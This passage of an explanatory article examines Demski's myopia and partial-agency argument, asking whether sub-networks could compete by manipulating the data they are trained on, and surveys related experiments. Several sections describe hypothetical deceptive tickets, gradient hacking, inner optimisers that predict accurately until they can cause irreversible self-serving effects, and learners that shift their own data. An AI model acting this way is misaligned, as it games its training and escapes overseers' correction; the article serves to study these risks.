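One reader complained that they had no idea what Demski meant by myopia and were even more confused after reading the post that was supposed to define it. Demski replied that he had been using the word as a "focusing object", a label for a group of related examples, and that any definition, including his own, was likely to be too hasty. He had introduced the term "partial agency" partly so that readers would not assume he meant one of the better-defined versions of myopia. He had doubts about that term too, and conceded in the opening post that the concept is "probably confused".

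Later writers have mostly kept to the narrower meaning. *Open Problems in Myopia*, which Hubinger co-wrote, calls an agent "time-limited myopic" if it gives no weight to future rewards. Such an agent, if trained to imitate a person, would never imitate badly now to make later imitation easier. LessWrong's reference page on *Myopia*, last edited in December 2024, describes a perfectly myopic system as optimising only for the current task, without trying to influence future outcomes. Neither definition excludes a hypothesis that gains weight by causing the event it is currently predicting.

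## Could parts of a neural network compete in the same way?

A Bayesian mixture shifts weight between many hypotheses, whereas gradient descent adjusts the parameters, or internal numbers, of a single neural network. Demski cautioned in the 2020 post that this difference could matter a lot, since his argument depends on hypotheses competing. He suggested two ways something like competition might arise inside a network.

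One possible form of competition comes from the randomness of training. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, estimates each adjustment from a small random batch of examples, so the parameters vary randomly as they improve. Training therefore tries many nearby settings of the parameters, and we could think of each setting as a hypothesis. Demski suggested that the most successful settings might be those that influence events so that nearby settings score badly, even if this raises the loss. This could happen only if the network affects the data it is trained on. Training would then evaluate small changes to the parameters on data that the current parameters had helped to produce, which could make the current setting look better than its neighbours. But unlike a mixture, a network runs one setting at a time and keeps no running score for the others.

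Demski connected this idea to gradient hacking, a hypothetical situation in which a trained system behaves in a way that influences how further training changes it.

### A network as a bag of hypotheses

His other suggestion relies on the lottery ticket hypothesis. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) proposed it to explain why large networks are easier to train than small ones. A lottery ticket is a small sub-network, present from the start of training, that can learn the task largely by itself. Frankle and Carbin found tickets by training a network, removing the connections with the smallest parameters, resetting the rest to their initial values, and training again. Repeating this over several rounds produced smaller tickets.

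One of Frankle and Carbin's networks had 266,000 parameters and learned to recognise handwritten digits. With only 21% of its parameters left, it reached its lowest loss on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network. Its performance fell back to the full network's only when 3.6% were left. When they kept the same 21% of connections but gave them new random starting values, the sub-network took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest loss as it had with the original values, and was half a percentage point less accurate.

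The hypothesis is only that such a sub-network exists. Frankle and Carbin also offered an "untested conjecture" that training finds and optimises a well-initialised subset of the parameters. Demski's suggestion needs something closer to the conjecture. He treats a large network as a collection of tickets, each in effect a hypothesis about all the data. In his deliberately simplified picture, a late layer has one neuron for each ticket. Gradient descent adjusts how much influence each neuron has, but does little to the tickets themselves beyond reinforcing good ones and weakening bad ones.

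If each ticket produced a complete forecast, this would closely resemble Bayes' rule. Suppose the network gives every ticket a score, converts the scores into weights by exponentiating them and rescaling them to add up to one, and averages the forecasts. For log loss, a step of gradient descent then gives

change in a ticket's score = learning rate × (its weight after a Bayesian update − its present weight)

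In the 100-hypothesis example, Bayes' rule raises the manipulator's weight from 0.01 to 0.476 when the event first happens, which multiplies its odds against each rival by 90. Gradient descent with a learning rate of one would raise its score by 0.466 and multiply those odds by 1.6, so the manipulator would still gain, but more slowly.

Real networks differ from this mixture in ways that make a takeover harder. Sub-networks share parameters and pass on intermediate results rather than complete forecasts. Training also changes the sub-networks. The 99 honest hypotheses in the mixture can never learn to expect the event, but if a sub-network gave the event too low a probability, training would push that probability up each time the event happened. The manipulator would therefore keep its advantage only until the others learned to expect the event.

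### How sub-networks compete

According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), the lottery ticket hypothesis has influenced theories of how networks train, although finding tickets before training remains impractical. Recent experiments confirm that parts of a network can compete, but these parts are less separate than the hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture.

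Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to label handwritten characters. The network could either find a matching character in its input and copy the label, or use associations memorised in training to choose among the labels in the input. Copying appeared first, and memorisation later displaced it. The two strategies competed for the network's first layer but shared the second. When the data allowed only copying, the network learned slowly, but it learned quickly if the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up memorising. Memorisation therefore helped copying to develop, even though it later displaced it.

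*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) proves that one circuit can also slow another's learning in a simplified transformer. The model completes pairs of items, either from memory or by finding the same pair earlier in its input. Memorisation develops first. Once the model can answer a question correctly from memory, almost no error is left for the lookup circuit to learn from. The lookup circuit's gradient shrinks to about *f* + (1 − *f*)*v* of its former size, where *f* is the share of questions about rare items, which cannot be memorised, and *v* is the share of the other questions where the usual pair does not apply. If both shares are 10%, the gradient shrinks to 19% of its former size. But the memorising circuit slows the lookup circuit by reducing the model's loss, whereas Demski's manipulator gains weight relative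 to its rivals by increasing their losses.

Musat and colleagues also trained a three-layer model in which three different circuits could do the lookup. The starting parameters determined which one won, sometimes indirectly. One circuit seemed to win only if a competitor started strong, apparently because that competitor suppressed the third circuit.

Competition for space also matters. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) studied small networks, mostly with 16 or 32 hidden neurons, that learn logical formulas. Some patterns that were close to a useful form before training never developed, and this happened more often on crowded neurons. A winning ticket was a set of patterns that worked well together.

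Large pretrained models may have no single winning ticket. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) fine-tuned language models with reinforcement learning, changing only a random 1% of the parameters. They tried 20 random selections, and nearly all did as well as training every parameter, although any two selections had only about 0.5% of their combined parameters in common. However, the selections were not 20 separate predictors, because the other 99% of the model was still running each time.

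None of these studies gave a sub-network a private way to influence the events it had to predict.

### A channel that training overlooks

Demski also described a way for training to go wrong without any competition. A network has an output X and an internal node Y. The loss actually depends on both, but the gradient calculation takes only X into account. Demski's rules for what the loss rewards produce a cycle:

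1. When X is low and close to Y, the gap between them widens.
2. When the gap is wide, X rises.
3. When X is high, the gap closes.
4. When the gap is narrow, X falls, and the cycle starts again.

No fixed loss function could literally reward all four moves. Each move would have to reduce the loss, so the loss would be lower at the end of the cycle than at the beginning, even though X and Y were back where they started. The rules make more sense as a description of where training pushes the network, because a gradient that leaves out Y doesn't necessarily point towards a lower loss.

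A simpler invented example has the same flaw. Suppose one parameter, *w*, sets both X and Y, so that X = Y = *w*, and the loss is (X − 2Y)². The true loss is then *w*², which is lowest when *w* is zero. But a gradient that treats Y as fixed pushes X towards a target of 2Y. If *w* is 1, the target is 2, so the update increases *w*. This also increases Y, which moves the target further away. A step from 1 to 1.2 raises the loss from 1 to 1.44, and further steps keep raising it.

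Demski called his example extremely artificial. He used it to show that when training does not account for one of the ways a network affects its loss, the result may not look like optimisation of anything. The example is only loosely analogous to the problem in a Bayesian mixture, because no part of the network gains at the expense of the others.

### Would training favour a manipulative sub-network?

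In the comments on his post, Demski imagined a malign ticket that sometimes passes on bad information as part of a manipulative strategy. Gradient descent weakens it on those occasions, but it is still the best ticket overall. The malign ticket also steers events towards situations that the other tickets predict badly, which keeps those tickets weak.

Hubinger asked whether such a ticket would have to be deceptive, meaning that it performs well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Using logs to make the world harder to predict might be so complicated that only a deceptive ticket would do it, in which case he thought the problem was probably no worse than gradient hacking. But if a ticket could start writing to the logs by chance and training then favoured it, the problem would be serious in its own right.

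Ofer, who had raised the objection about evolutionary algorithms, did not see why training would favour a ticket that wrote to the logs at random. Hubinger answered that a ticket should be better than the others at predicting text it generates itself. He acknowledged that this works only if the network has to predict the logs directly.

Suppose a ticket writes one of ten digits in the log, following a rule that no other ticket has learned. If the network must predict the digit, the ticket has no loss, while a rival that assigns equal probability to all ten loses 2.3 nats. If the network must instead predict what people do after reading the digit, the ticket also has to predict their reaction. Training could teach it this if people reacted consistently, but any other ticket with access to the digit could learn the same thing.

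Vaniver considered active learning, in which a model helps choose its own training examples. Sub-networks might then compete to bring in examples that suit them. Vaniver found it hard to see this as a fault, because a sub-network that does particularly well must contain information about the data that the rest of the model lacks. It would be a fault only if the model had manufactured that information, like someone who writes a story and then wins trivia contests about it. Demski's manipulator fits this description, since its information about the future is true only because of its message.

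Pattern, the reader who had blamed the engineering, asked how parts of a network could compete over a training set. Demski agreed that his argument doesn't apply to training data that can't be manipulated. It applies most directly to online learning, because the system may have influenced the events it learns from. But he added that a network can also learn a method of learning, which it uses after training. That method could have the same weakness even if the training set was fixed.

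The reinforcement learning that Adewuyi and colleagues used falls between these cases. The model learns from answers it generates itself, but its answers do not change the questions or how answers are marked.

### Sub-networks with goals

A deceptive ticket would be an inner optimiser, a part of a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Demski had argued that training tends not to reward manipulation whose benefits other parts can share. In *Partial Agency*, he warned that this is not a direct argument against inner optimisers, for two reasons.

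One reason is that an inner optimiser may not have to share the benefits of its strategy. Other parts of the network can benefit only if they have the information needed to exploit the results, and few would. Training would then keep strengthening the inner optimiser instead of more short-sighted alternatives. The other reason is that an inner optimiser doesn't need to manipulate its training data. It could give short-sighted answers throughout training while having longer-term goals, or have short-term goals that differ from the ones its designers intended.

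In the same discussion as her two-outcome model, Kosoy raised the similar possibility that some hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture might themselves be agents. Unlike the manipulator, which has one fixed message, such a hypothesis would have to plan. It could predict accurately to gain weight until it was able to make a prediction whose irreversible effects served its own goal. If that prediction was wrong, the hypothesis would lose weight, but perhaps too late to prevent those effects. It would gain even more weight if the prediction was self-fulfilling.

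### Experiments on hidden incentives

The experiments closest to Demski's argument test whether changing the training method can lead learners to influence their own data. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) compared ordinary training with population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%.

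In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction without trying to influence them was zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable in the next round. In another test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by 0.5 points in the current round and raised it by 1 point in the next. The training rule counted only the current round, so the agent was supposed to defect.

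Ordinary gradient-based training almost always produced the intended behaviour, but population-based training often did not, especially with large populations. It failed even when the replacements took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperators tend to have higher scores when the algorithm compares them. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, could fail for a similar reason without any population. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

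The researchers then moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's sacrifice benefited whichever one came next. The unwanted behaviour fell nearly to its level under ordinary training, although with ten learners and replacement after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The result supports Demski's argument about free riders, since selection favoured the sacrifice much less once another learner received the benefit.

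Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much the articles interested them. With 20 learners, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. When the two methods were compared at equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change only above 60% accuracy. Moving the learners between environments did not work well here.

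These learners succeeded by making their own future easier to predict. None of them had a way to make shared events harder for rivals to predict, which is how Demski's manipulator succeeds.

### Tessellating Hills

A toy model called Tessellating Hills, posted on LessWrong in February 2020, shows a different kind of harmful selection. It illustrates an idea from John Wentworth's essay *Demons in Imperfect Search*. When a search uses only local information, patterns that influence its direction can sustain themselves, even if they prevent it from finding better solutions.

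The model uses gradient descent, with some random noise, to minimise

loss = −x₀ + 0.0025 × (x₁s₁ + x₂s₂ + … + x₁₆s₁₆)

Each s is a repeating pattern of hills made from five random waves. The main way to reduce the loss is to increase x₀. But moving further along x₇, for example, strengthens s₇. If the slopes of s₇ happen to push the search further along x₇, the pattern reinforces itself.

In a run of 5,000 steps, x₀ rose steadily for about 2,500. A self-reinforcing combination of patterns then grew rapidly, and from about step 4,000 the search was stuck in a valley. One commenter reproduced the effect with a single pattern and doubted that selection between patterns was responsible. The commenter suggested that the search might have caught on the first slanting ridge it met. The model's author agreed with another reader that the model was contrived, and said it provided little evidence about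 how common the effect is in practice.

The model resembles Demski's argument in that something can grow by steering the process that selects it, even though this makes the overall result worse. But the model contains no forecasts and no events to influence, and its patterns affect only the path of the search across a fixed landscape. Neither this model, nor Krueger and colleagues' experiments, nor the later studies of competing circuits test his mechanism directly.
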